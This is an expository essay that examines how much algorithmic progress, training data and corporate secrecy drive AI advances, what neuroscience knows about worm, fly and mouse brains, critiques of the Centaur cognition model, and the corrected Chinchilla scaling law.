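In hindsight, the components all helped people train larger networks on more data. Residual connections made deep networks trainable, and the transformer made good use of parallel chips. A reader in 2017 could have favoured methods with this aim and done better than by guessing. But many methods had the same aim, and attempts to measure algorithmic progress provide evidence that small experiments cannot reliably separate the important ones from the rest.

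### How much have methods improved?

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same performance with less computation. Anson Ho and others published the best-known estimate of its rate in 2024, after fitting a statistical model to data on hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computation needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. Efficiency therefore grew by a factor of 2.83 a year, or about 22,000 over the whole period. Growth in computing budgets contributed more, a factor of about ten million.

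A 22,000-fold gain is hard to reconcile with the audits, in which most new methods did little. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find its source. They took a small transformer, changed one component at a time and measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same error. Most changes reduced the computation by less than a factor of two. The changes included the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older network that reads one word at a time. All of them together reduced the computation by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate reductions would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

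Much more of the gain appeared when the researchers varied the scale. They trained transformers of up to 29 million weights and LSTMs of up to about 20 million. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target error, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If the trend continues to the computing budgets of 2023, the original transformer would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 352.

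The other change whose value grew with scale was a correction to how developers divided computation between larger networks and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, working with OpenAI, recommended using most of any extra computation for larger networks. Two years later DeepMind researchers found that the amount of text should grow as fast as the network, and tested their conclusion on a model called Chinchilla. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this correction reduced the computation needed by a factor of 3.7, and that all the other improvements in their total reduced it by a factor of 2.6. Multiplied by the transformer's factor, these give a total of roughly 3,400. Because the factors multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is by their logarithms, which gives the transformer 72% of the gain and the transformer and the correction together 88%.

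The exact figures are uncertain. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho's review of this research for Epoch AI's newsletter, points out that the experiments are about five orders of magnitude smaller than the budgets to which the results apply. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that few people have tried to find good settings for large LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap. But when they varied the estimated difference in scaling by 25% in either direction, the two changes still accounted for most of the gain. A separate survey, Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, similarly credits the transformer with a 10- to 50-fold saving in training at large scale, and multi-query attention, a later refinement, with none.

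If the transformer's advantage grows with scale, a researcher who tried it only on very small models would have seen a modest gain, like those from many lesser ideas. Gundlach and colleagues think some methods might even make small models worse and large ones better. To find such methods, researchers have to pay for large experiments.

On their account, deep-learning research as a whole could bring artificial general intelligence closer even if the typical paper contributes nothing. To show that the field contributes nothing, a pessimist would have to show that its few successful ideas don't help either.

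### Better methods or better data?

Gundlach and colleagues did not test improvements in training data, which may matter more than improvements in methods, as Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). In 2019 developers trained models on lightly filtered web pages. They now select and process text much more carefully, and train on a good deal of text generated by other models.

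In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. The newest data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and the newest recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Using both cut it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years, compared with the 44 that multiplying the separate gains would have given.

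These were very small models, and the balance could be different in large ones. Small networks have less capacity to spare for useless text, so careful selection helps them more. Patel and Han also think that the main value of better recipes was to make large amounts of computation usable. Training a huge network can fail in many ways, and an experiment with only small models doesn't measure the value of the research that prevents those failures. Still, their result is a reason for caution about judging the field by its new architectures. The audits mostly tested new methods, but some of the largest gains may have come from cleaning the text of web pages.

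### Sixfold a year

The studies so far measured how well models predict text or answer easy questions. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, wanted an estimate based on a wide range of abilities. The difficulty is that no benchmark lasts long enough. Early models all score near zero on a hard one, and later models all score near 100% on an easy one. They therefore combined 38 benchmarks and 179 models on a single scale, using the formula

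score = σ(α × (C − D)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability on that benchmark. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. A computer searches for the values that best fit all 1,324 known scores. The search doesn't use the models' release dates or the amount of computation used to train them.

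The second step brings in computation:

C = k × ln(F) + b.

F is the number of operations used in training, k is how much capability extra computation adds, and b is the quality of the methods and data. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models. The models in each family differ in size but share a training recipe, so differences in capability should come from computation alone. The average value of k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To match one year's rise through computation alone, a developer would have to multiply F by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

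Over three years, sixfold a year comes to 6 × 6 × 6 = 216. A training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $460,000 three years from now for the same capability, even if chips became no cheaper. If a developer kept spending $100 million, its models' capability would rise over those three years by about 0.9 on the scale, or 0.3 a year. That is roughly 85% of the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5, though it doesn't make a model 216 times as capable in any ordinary sense. The leading models improved by 0.55 a year, so by this estimate better methods and data supplied a little over half of the improvement and larger budgets the rest.

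The estimate is very uncertain because it depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of 4 a year, and the Llama 3.1 family alone gives a factor of 20. Ho and colleagues give an overall range of 1 to 50 a year, which compounds over three years to anything from no gain to a factor of 125,000.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives an even higher estimate for developers catching up to existing capabilities. It finds that the least computation used to reach a given level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that the result depends heavily on a few models, notably Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with enormous amounts of computation. If the first model to reach a level used far more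 computation than it needed, the next one will make progress look faster than it was.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Gain over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Recipes and data in small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 3.9 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining methods, extrapolated to large models, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 9.3 |
| Ho and others, 2024 | Text prediction across published models, 2012–2023 | 2.83 | 23 |
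| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark scores of leading models | 6 | 216 |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at each level of capability, 2023–2025 | 16–60 | 4,100–216,000 |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The experiments at the top of the table can include only published methods. Estimates from benchmark scores also include the effect of secret methods, without showing what those methods are. They may exaggerate progress, because developers can train models on material that resembles the tests. They may also miss computation done outside a model's own training. DistilBERT, a small model from 2019, kept 97% of the ability of a larger model, BERT, with about 3% of the training computation, but only because it could imitate BERT.

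The measured rate of progress also depends on which model is used as the baseline. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that as such models grow, their efficiency rises by 63% a year relative to the LSTM but stays at a constant factor of two relative to an ordinary transformer. In his review for Epoch AI, Ho also notes a criticism that the 2024 estimate could be up to nine times too fast, because it assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. His own best guess, counting all stages of training, is a tenfold improvement a year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50.

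### Anthropic's figures

Outsiders have to estimate how much computation most leading models used, but Kaplan, who co-wrote the 2020 advice on budgets and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, knows the figures for Claude. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Our World in Data gives an estimate of about 9.4 × 10^26 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the highest for any model.

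Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models, so its strongest may still have needed more than 10^26 operations, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to backslashN in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Kaplan also calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers use it to run experiments and generate training data, and the total for a single training run leaves much of this out, so a final run that uses little computation may depend on many experiments that used a lot.

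Kaplan also published how well each Claude model predicted text at the end of pretraining. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, compares these figures with scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all had a prediction error of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. OpenAI's models are a clearer example. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3, with an error of 0.876 against 0.902, but scored only 137 on the index, while o3 scored 149. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning, which a measure based on pretraining alone, like the 2024 estimate, does not capture.

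Pretraining has improved too. The error of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did between 2022 and 2025, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). The capability index did not speed up nearly as much, so there is no simple conversion between the two measures.

Companies may also mean something different by algorithmic progress. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that every few months they compare the compute used to train a new model with what their previous methods would have needed to match it. In his invented example, a company uses 3 × 10^25 operations to train a model that would have taken 10^26 with the old methods, a gain of about three. Because the two sets of methods are only months apart, both include old ideas such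 as the transformer. If he is right, high figures from inside companies mostly reflect recent work rather than the enormous gain from abandoning LSTMs.

### Research that companies do not publish

Large companies produced and published several of the components traced above. Google's researchers described the transformer in enough detail for OpenAI to build GPT on it. By 2023 this had changed, and OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size, architecture, training data and the computation used. According to Our World in Data, about half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database have no figure for training computation, and many of these are the newest leading models. When Anthropic disclosed its figures, McCandlish, now also at Anthropic, said that laboratories usually keep them secret for competitive reasons (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

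Even outsiders with special access can tell the public little. Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit evaluator, examine how much AI speeds up the company's research. According to the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Anthropic concedes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the public cannot see what goes on inside AI laboratories.

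Secrecy is only part of the reason decisive research has moved into a few companies. If the best ideas show their value only at large scale, researchers with small budgets can neither recognise them nor use them fully. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with the most computation have gained far more from algorithmic progress than everyone else. Public research continues, and DeepSeek published the details of R1 when OpenAI would not describe o1. But every component in the list above is nearly two years old or older, partly because it takes time to see which ideas last, and partly because nobody outside the companies knows what they have added since.

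The contribution claim is now more plausible, because if companies keep their best methods to themselves, the average published paper probably accounts for even less of the progress than it used to. But the claim is also less important, because it covers only papers, and a growing share of the research that improves the leading models is never published.

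## How much is known about the human cognition that AI is meant to match?

Few of the components traced so far came from a theory of how people think. Vaswani and colleagues dropped word-by-word processing because it was slow on parallel chips, and residual connections were introduced to fix deep networks that failed to train. This fits the claim that the field does not understand the cognition it is trying to reproduce. But some older ideas in deep learning came from research on brains and animals, and neuroscientists have learned a good deal since engineers borrowed them.

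### What deep learning took from the brain

The unit in a neural network began as a model of a nerve cell, or neuron. A neuron receives signals from other neurons through junctions called synapses, and if the combined signal is strong enough, it fires a brief electrical pulse called a spike. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts reduced this to a unit that switches on when its inputs are large enough, and they proved that networks of such units can compute any logical function. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958 had adjustable weights, so it could learn to classify patterns. *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning* (Millière, 2024) traces the development from these models to today's networks.

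Research on vision gave neural networks one way to arrange their layers. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to an edge at a particular angle, and other cells that respond to the same edge anywhere in a wider area. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built a network that alternated layers modelled on these two kinds of cell. Its successors, convolutional networks, apply the same small feature detector across the whole image, so they can recognise a feature wherever it appears.

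Reinforcement learning has roots in the study of animal learning. The psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed in 1972 that animals learn from the difference between the reward they get and the reward they expected:

new expectation = old expectation + α × (reward − old expectation).

The learning rate α is between 0 and 1. Suppose α is 0.5 and an animal starts by expecting a reward of 0.5. A reward of 1 raises the expectation to 0.75, and a second raises it to 0.875. If no reward comes the third time, the expectation falls to about 0.44. Neuroscientists later found that some neurons that release dopamine behave much like the term in brackets. They fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when an expected reward fails to arrive.

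This list omits two important abilities because nobody knows how brains achieve them. One is credit assignment, working out which of a vast number of synapses to change after a mistake. Backpropagation does this by sending the error back through the same weights that carried the signal forward. Synapses mostly carry signals one way, and neuroscientists have not established what brains do instead. The other is learning from few examples. Most language models see vastly more words than a child does, as Millière notes, and no theory of the brain explains how the child learns from so few.

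### Three levels of explanation

People can understand one aspect of a system without understanding the rest. The neuroscientists David Marr and Tomaso Poggio distinguished three levels of explanation. The computational level is the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level is the procedure it uses, and the implementation level is the hardware that carries out the procedure. For a calculator, the problem is adding two numbers, the procedure is adding binary digits from right to left and carrying a one where necessary, and the hardware is transistors wired into logic gates. Another machine could follow the same procedure with cogwheels.

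Researchers can precisely define the problem a brain is solving only for narrow abilities, such as detecting motion in a video or winning as much as possible from two slot machines with unknown odds. Nobody has an equally precise definition of the problem a person solves when understanding a joke or choosing a research topic.

Theories of procedure are narrow too. Prospect theory, one of the most influential in psychology, describes how people choose between options but not how they learn, plan or explore, as Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) point out in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. Psychologists have also built programs called cognitive architectures, such as Soar and ACT-R, which combine memory, learning and decision-making in one system. These are serious attempts at a general theory, but researchers do not agree that either is correct.

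Biologists understand in detail how a neuron fires, and they have identified hundreds of types of neuron in the human brain. They know much less about how neurons carry out a procedure. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, note that specialists disagree even about how to divide the brain into areas, and that nobody knows how most areas' outputs depend on their inputs.

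### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

Many neuroscientists think their main problem is a shortage of data. Jonas and Kording doubted that more data would be enough, so they applied the field's standard methods to a system that engineers already understand completely. They chose the MOS 6502, a processor with 3,510 transistors that was used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in the Atari games console. Hobbyists had photographed the chip under a microscope, worked out how every transistor was connected and written an exact simulation, so Jonas and Kording could record everything in the chip while it started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

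They first disabled one transistor at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to parts of the brain. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any of another 1,565 made no difference. Disabling any of the other 385 stopped one or two of the games. These 385 carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that one game needed and another did not, but a researcher who didn't know how the chip worked might conclude that some of them were specific to Donkey Kong.

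Other methods were misleading in similar ways. Some transistors switched on more often when the last pixel on the screen had a particular brightness, just as some neurons respond to particular sights. But those Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting the brightness. Average activity in regions of the chip had rhythms like those in brain recordings, but the rhythms were a by-product of the computation. A statistical method for tracing influence between regions found some real connections and missed others. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six signals, some matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing. This was correct, but it explained far less than an engineering student learns about how a processor fetches and carries out an instruction.

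Brains differ from processors, and large brains have more specialised parts, so some of these methods may work better on them. Jonas and Kording also studied only three games, and they think disabling transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. But in most ways the chip was easier to study than a brain, because it has only one type of transistor and no randomness, and they could record all of it. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (Gurushankar and Grover, 2021) later found that, under certain assumptions, no general procedure can reverse-engineer every computing system, though researchers can still succeed with particular ones.

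The hobbyists could simulate the chip and run the games without working out its design from its activity, because they knew how all the transistors were connected and exactly what a transistor does. Neuroscientists now know how all the neurons are connected in a few small animals, but they don't know exactly what a neuron does.

### The worm

*Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long, has 302 neurons. Biologists published most of its wiring diagram in 1986 but left a large gap in the part covering the nerve cord along its belly. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) describes such diagrams as probably necessary for understanding a nervous system but perhaps not sufficient.

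In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested how well a worm's neural wiring predicts the way its neurons respond to one another. They used light to activate one neuron at a time in 113 worms and recorded how other neurons responded. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head, and found reliable signals in 6% of the measured pairs. Then they simulated the same experiment using the wiring diagram and standard assumptions about how neurons behave. Pairs with strong simulated responses tended to have stronger real ones, but across all pairs, the simulation predicted the size of the responses less accurately than simply using the average response for every pair.

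The wiring diagram omits some of the ways neurons communicate outside synapses, such as by releasing chemicals that drift to other neurons. In mutant worms that lack much of this signalling, the diagram predicted the responses better, though still poorly. Randi and colleagues also let a computer choose the best strength for each connection and whether it excited or inhibited the next neuron. This helped too, but most of the mismatch remained. Part of it could be due to the experiment, because the worms could not move and were less active than normal.

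After four decades of work on the neural wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, nobody has fully simulated its behaviour, though a project called OpenWorm is still trying. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) covers a core group of neurons involved in moving forwards and backwards, which is a small part of one of the simplest nervous systems that biologists study.

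### The fly

Fruit flies have far more neurons than worms, but their wiring has been surprisingly informative. In 2024 researchers completed the first wiring diagram of an adult fly's whole brain (Rivera, *Researchers Create First Adult Fruit Fly Brain Connectome*, 2024). Others had already mapped parts of the fly's visual circuits. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues combined these partial maps into a simulated network of 45,669 neurons of 64 types (*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, 2024).

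The maps gave Lappalainen and colleagues the connections but not the strength of each synapse or how quickly each neuron reacts. They assumed that neurons of the same type behave alike, which left only 734 unknown numbers. They found values for these by training the network with gradient descent to detect motion in videos, without using recordings of real neurons. They repeated this 50 times, with different results, and compared the ten best networks with 26 earlier studies of living flies. The ten networks' typical prediction of whether a type of neuron responds more to light or to darkness was right for all 32 types where biologists knew the answer. The networks also correctly identified the best-known neurons that detect the direction of motion.

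Both the wiring and the task were necessary. When the researchers used the real wiring but random values for the unknown numbers, the network got the preferences for light or darkness right but did badly on direction. Training on the task with only a rough map of which types of neuron connect to each other also gave poor predictions. In Marr's terms, the researchers learned a lot about the procedure by combining knowledge of the hardware with a precise description of the problem. This approach worked because biologists already knew what problem this part of the fly's brain solves.

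A wiring diagram can sometimes suggest what problem a group of neurons solves. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, used the connections of six types of fly neuron to predict that these neurons help the fly see shapes. Experiments can test this hypothesis, which is much more specific than any that researchers could have formed without the diagram.

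By 2026 researchers had maps of both the fly's brain and its nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord. One covers the 166,700 neurons of a male fly, according to WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, used a similar map of a female to simulate 172,433 neurons. They did not train the simulation, and they kept the settings of an earlier model of the fly's brain. They stimulated 15 pathways with known roles. Seven behaved as expected, four failed, and four worked only in part or with help. For example, a neuron that triggers escape did not activate the muscle for take-off, because the map does not show an electrical connection that also links them in a real fly. The pathway worked once the researchers added this connection by hand.

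The researchers then connected the network to a simulated fly body and put it in arenas with walls and sources of smell. The simulated fly reached 95% of the sources. With a network that had the same number of connections per neuron but shuffled partners, it reached 18%, and by walking randomly it reached 7%. The specific wiring clearly mattered, but it did not account for the whole result, because the researchers wrote the steering rule. That rule calculated the direction of the turn from the difference in smell between left and right, and the network determined whether the fly was attracted or repelled, and how strongly.

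The simulated fly also had an unrealistic sense of smell. Any smell activated about 68% of the neurons in one memory centre, compared with 5–10% in real flies. This affected learning. When the researchers paired a smell with a simulated dopamine signal that weakened certain synapses, flies that had all approached the smell began to avoid it. But they also began to avoid it when the signal came without any smell. The flies learned to avoid just the smells that came with the signal only after the researchers cut one class of connections to 15% of its original strength.

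*The cyborg fly* (2026) reports that reflexes also work when two whole nervous systems, one female and one male, control a body, but that coordination needs stand-ins. It also shows how much results depend on the way researchers read a map. In the 2024 brain map, strong stimulation of the sugar sensors makes a neuron that controls the mouthparts fire about 91 times a second, and in the female's map about half as often. Minnick and colleagues used the same female and the same model of a neuron but got 1.9 times a second. They made no corrections to the map, and the two groups also counted different numbers of neurons and synapses.

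### The mouse

Mice are much closer to humans than flies are, but researchers have mapped a much smaller fraction of the mouse brain than of the fly brain. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (2025) combines the wiring of about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain with recordings from about 75,000 of its neurons as the mouse watched videos, so researchers can compare a neuron's connections with what it does. But a mouse's whole brain is several hundred cubic millimetres, and a human's is more than a thousand times larger.

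Some basic facts about the brain's organisation are also still changing. Most maps divide the mouse's motor cortex, which plans and controls movement, into a primary and a secondary area. *最详细小鼠大脑运动皮层图谱绘成* (刘, 2026) reports on a study that analysed 547 experiments on where the motor cortex sends its signals and found 16 areas instead. Two other methods, tracing single neurons and identifying types of cell, gave the same 16. The study also found that the primary and secondary areas work together to send signals to the brainstem and spinal cord, whereas scientists had thought that one ranked above the other. This is progress, but it also suggests that neuroscientists are far from explaining human cognition such as planning a holiday.

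### What do language models mimic?

A system can mimic people by producing the same outputs or by using the same process. A person and a pocket calculator both get 408 for 17 × 24, but by different processes. Language models learn from text, which is a product of human thought. A published proof, for example, usually leaves out the false starts and doesn't describe what happened in the mathematician's brain. Training rewards a model for predicting the text, whatever process it uses. The model might develop something like the human process if that is a good way to predict what people write, but training doesn't require it.

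The clearest attempt to mimic human behaviour is Centaur, which Binz and colleagues built from the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1. They collected data from 160 psychology experiments on gambling, memory, learning and other subjects, in which about 60,000 people made more than ten million choices. They described each experiment in words, including every choice a participant made, and trained the model to predict the choices. They kept the original weights fixed and trained only extra ones, equal in number to 0.15% of the total.

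The table gives the average error of Centaur, the unmodified Llama and psychologists' specialised models. As in pretraining, the error is calculated from the probability that a model gave to what the person did.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in known experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Known experiment with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
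| Gambling task with a third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

An error of 0.44 corresponds to a probability of about 64% for the person's actual choice, and 0.56 to about 57%. Centaur beat the specialised model in all but one of the experiments for which the researchers had one. The comparison somewhat favours Centaur, because psychologists usually fit their models to each person separately but here had to use the same settings for everyone. Still, a model that predicts choices this well for new people and new tasks has learned something about human behaviour.

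### Does prediction explain anything?

Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition, and many psychologists objected. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that Centaur leads away from such a theory because it proposes no mechanism. They point out that a theory of the mind should rule out some kinds of behaviour. For example, Soar and ACT-R cannot produce a person who remembers long lists better than short ones, whereas Centaur could learn to predict such a person if its training data contained enough of them. Orr and colleagues also note that the model has 7,000 times as many weights as there were choices in the data. That figure overstates the problem, because Binz and colleagues trained only about 100 million of the weights, though this is still ten trained weights for every choice.

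Other tests found behaviour that no human could produce. The psychologist Bowers (2025) reported that Centaur sometimes repeated a list of 256 digits perfectly, whereas most people manage about seven. It could also respond accurately within a millisecond when asked to. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), a longer critique, adds that even a model without these faults might not explain anything, since a model can predict behaviour without explaining it.

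Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested whether Centaur can behave like a person and not just predict one. A rule can predict someone's choices well without reproducing their behavior. For example, if someone chooses the left-hand slot machine 50 times, notices that it has stopped paying, and then chooses the right-hand one 50 times, the rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But a player who follows that rule never switches machines.

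Namazova and colleagues gave Centaur a task like this, in which the better machine paid out 80% of the time and the odds reversed halfway through. Centaur was better than the unmodified Llama at predicting a simulated learner that used the Rescorla–Wagner rule. But when it played on its own, it adapted less well than Llama, and in some runs it never switched. Unlike people, it did not explore more in another gambling task when it had more turns left. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur behaved much like people in that task, but they had compared average winnings and a general measure of exploration. Namazova and colleagues compared how choices changed from turn to turn. Centaur seems able to match people on average and still miss the pattern that the experiment was designed to reveal.

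In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) suspected that Centaur was relying on shortcuts. In four tasks, they removed the instructions to participants or replaced them with an order to always answer J. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models did. Liu and Ding concluded that it does not really understand the instructions.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the text still included the participant's earlier choices and their results. The participant had not been answering J every time, so a good predictor of that person should ignore the instruction to do so. A third version of the test, in which Liu and Ding removed everything except the list of choices, gives stronger evidence. Centaur still won on two of the four tasks, so some of its success there probably comes from simple patterns such as a tendency to repeat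 or alternate. It did best in every task when it had the full text, though. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, quoted in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, thinks that four tasks are too few to refute the approach but enough to shift the burden of proof.

A model can help people find explanations even if it provides none itself. Binz and colleagues give an example in which people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. From the data, DeepSeek-R1 generated the hypothesis that people choose the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This fitted the choices better than the three existing theories but much worse than Centaur did. The researchers looked at the choices that only Centaur had predicted and noticed that people sometimes preferred a product with fewer positive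 ratings if a more reliable expert liked it. They replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, which fitted as well as Centaur and is simple enough to state in a sentence.

*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) extends this idea. AI agents developed theories using 50 experiments on participants simulated by Centaur. The researchers then tested these theories in ten experiments with real people and found that such theories can carry over to humans. Centaur may therefore help psychologists understand human cognition even if it works nothing like a mind.

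### Do networks and people think alike?

Binz and colleagues also found that Centaur's internal activity predicted the brain scans of people doing a decision task better than Llama's did, although Centaur had not been trained on brain data. But in the microprocessor experiment, some of the chip's transistors tracked the brightness of the screen without helping to set it, so related activity does not prove that two systems work in the same way. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes a similar point about behaviour. Inferring a human-like mind from human-like outputs requires assuming that a mind is defined by what it does, which itself needs an argument.

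The evidence from other networks is mixed. People reason better about familiar and plausible subjects than about abstract ones, and Millière reports that language models do too. But Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues argue in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2023) that networks account for almost none of psychology's findings about vision, even though they had matched people at labelling images years before. Millière considers it an open question whether the mechanisms inside language models resemble human ones. Researchers would need to understand both the brain and the networks to answer it, and interpretability research has made only partial progress on the networks.

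### When ignorance matters

The ignorance claim is largely right about mechanism. Nobody can explain how a human brain understands a sentence or forms a plan, and research on the worm suggests that even a complete wiring diagram would not be enough to explain it. The claim would be wrong if it meant that nothing is known, because researchers can predict what many neurons in a fly's visual system do, and psychologists can describe human behaviour in great detail, including its typical mistakes.

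Knowledge of behaviour is enough to set a target for AI. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence depends on the rewards a system earns, Chollet's on how efficiently it learns, and the ten-ability score on its test results. None of them requires a system to work like a brain. Not knowing how the brain works is therefore an obstacle to AGI only if engineers have to copy it, and people built aeroplanes without copying the way birds flap their wings.

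How much AI research depends on understanding human cognition might differ between abilities. Engineers trained networks to write grammatical sentences without knowing how people do it. For continual learning and learning from few examples, the brain is still the best working example. If engineers cannot find their own methods for these, gaps in neuroscientists' knowledge of learning will matter much more than gaps in their knowledge of grammar.

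## Do researchers understand the systems they have trained?

Engineers could do without a theory of the brain if they understood their own networks well enough to know what to change next. In December 2017, researchers argued publicly about whether they do. Ali Rahimi of Google said in an award talk at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, that machine learning had become alchemy. Alchemists worked by trial and error until physics and chemistry replaced their methods (Synced, 2017).

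In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun called Rahimi's comparison of machine learning to alchemy insulting and wrong. He argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as steam engines came before thermodynamics, because theorists prefer simple problems and take up complex ones only when they matter in practice. He also thought insisting on theory had already done harm. Nobody could prove that training a neural network would find good weights, so the field abandoned networks for over ten years in favour of methods that came with proofs, despite evidence that networks often worked well.

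In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi said he wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that would let researchers pass on what they knew, because the field looked like magic to newcomers. He didn't think mathematics for its own sake would help.

LeCun is right about steam engines, but engineers without a theory have trouble when the next machine is much bigger than the last. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, an AI researcher whom VentureBeat quoted later in the dispute, contrasted large language models with dams. Engineers know what a dam of any size will take because theory covers the basic dynamics, and he thought the models had no comparable theory. Developers do, however, have a rule for one quantity that carries over to larger models.

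### Predicting a model's error

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its training data and the computation used. The best known comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), the DeepMind team behind Chinchilla. They trained more than 400 language models and fitted this formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

L is the model's average error per token at the end of pretraining, N is its number of weights, and D is the number of tokens in its training text. E is the error that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited text, because text is not fully predictable. A and B determine how much error a limited network and limited text add. The exponents a and b determine how fast those additions shrink as N and D grow.

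The published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a chart, and found that the constants fitted them badly. Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program had stopped too early. They had also rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which is enough to inflate the last term by about 13% for a typical body of text. The corrected formula is

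L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

Chinchilla has 70 billion weights, and DeepMind trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. The second term is then 0.0815 and the third 0.0752, so the predicted error is 1.974. At that error, the network typically assigns a probability of about 14% to the token that actually came next. Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so DeepMind could have used the same amount to train a network four times as large on a quarter of the text. The second term would have fallen to 0.0503, but the third would have risen to 0.1248, for a total of 1.992. The smaller network predicts text better and takes less computation to run.

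The original constants imply that developers should train on about 70 tokens per weight, whereas the corrected ones imply about 20, which is the ratio DeepMind had chosen for Chinchilla using other methods.

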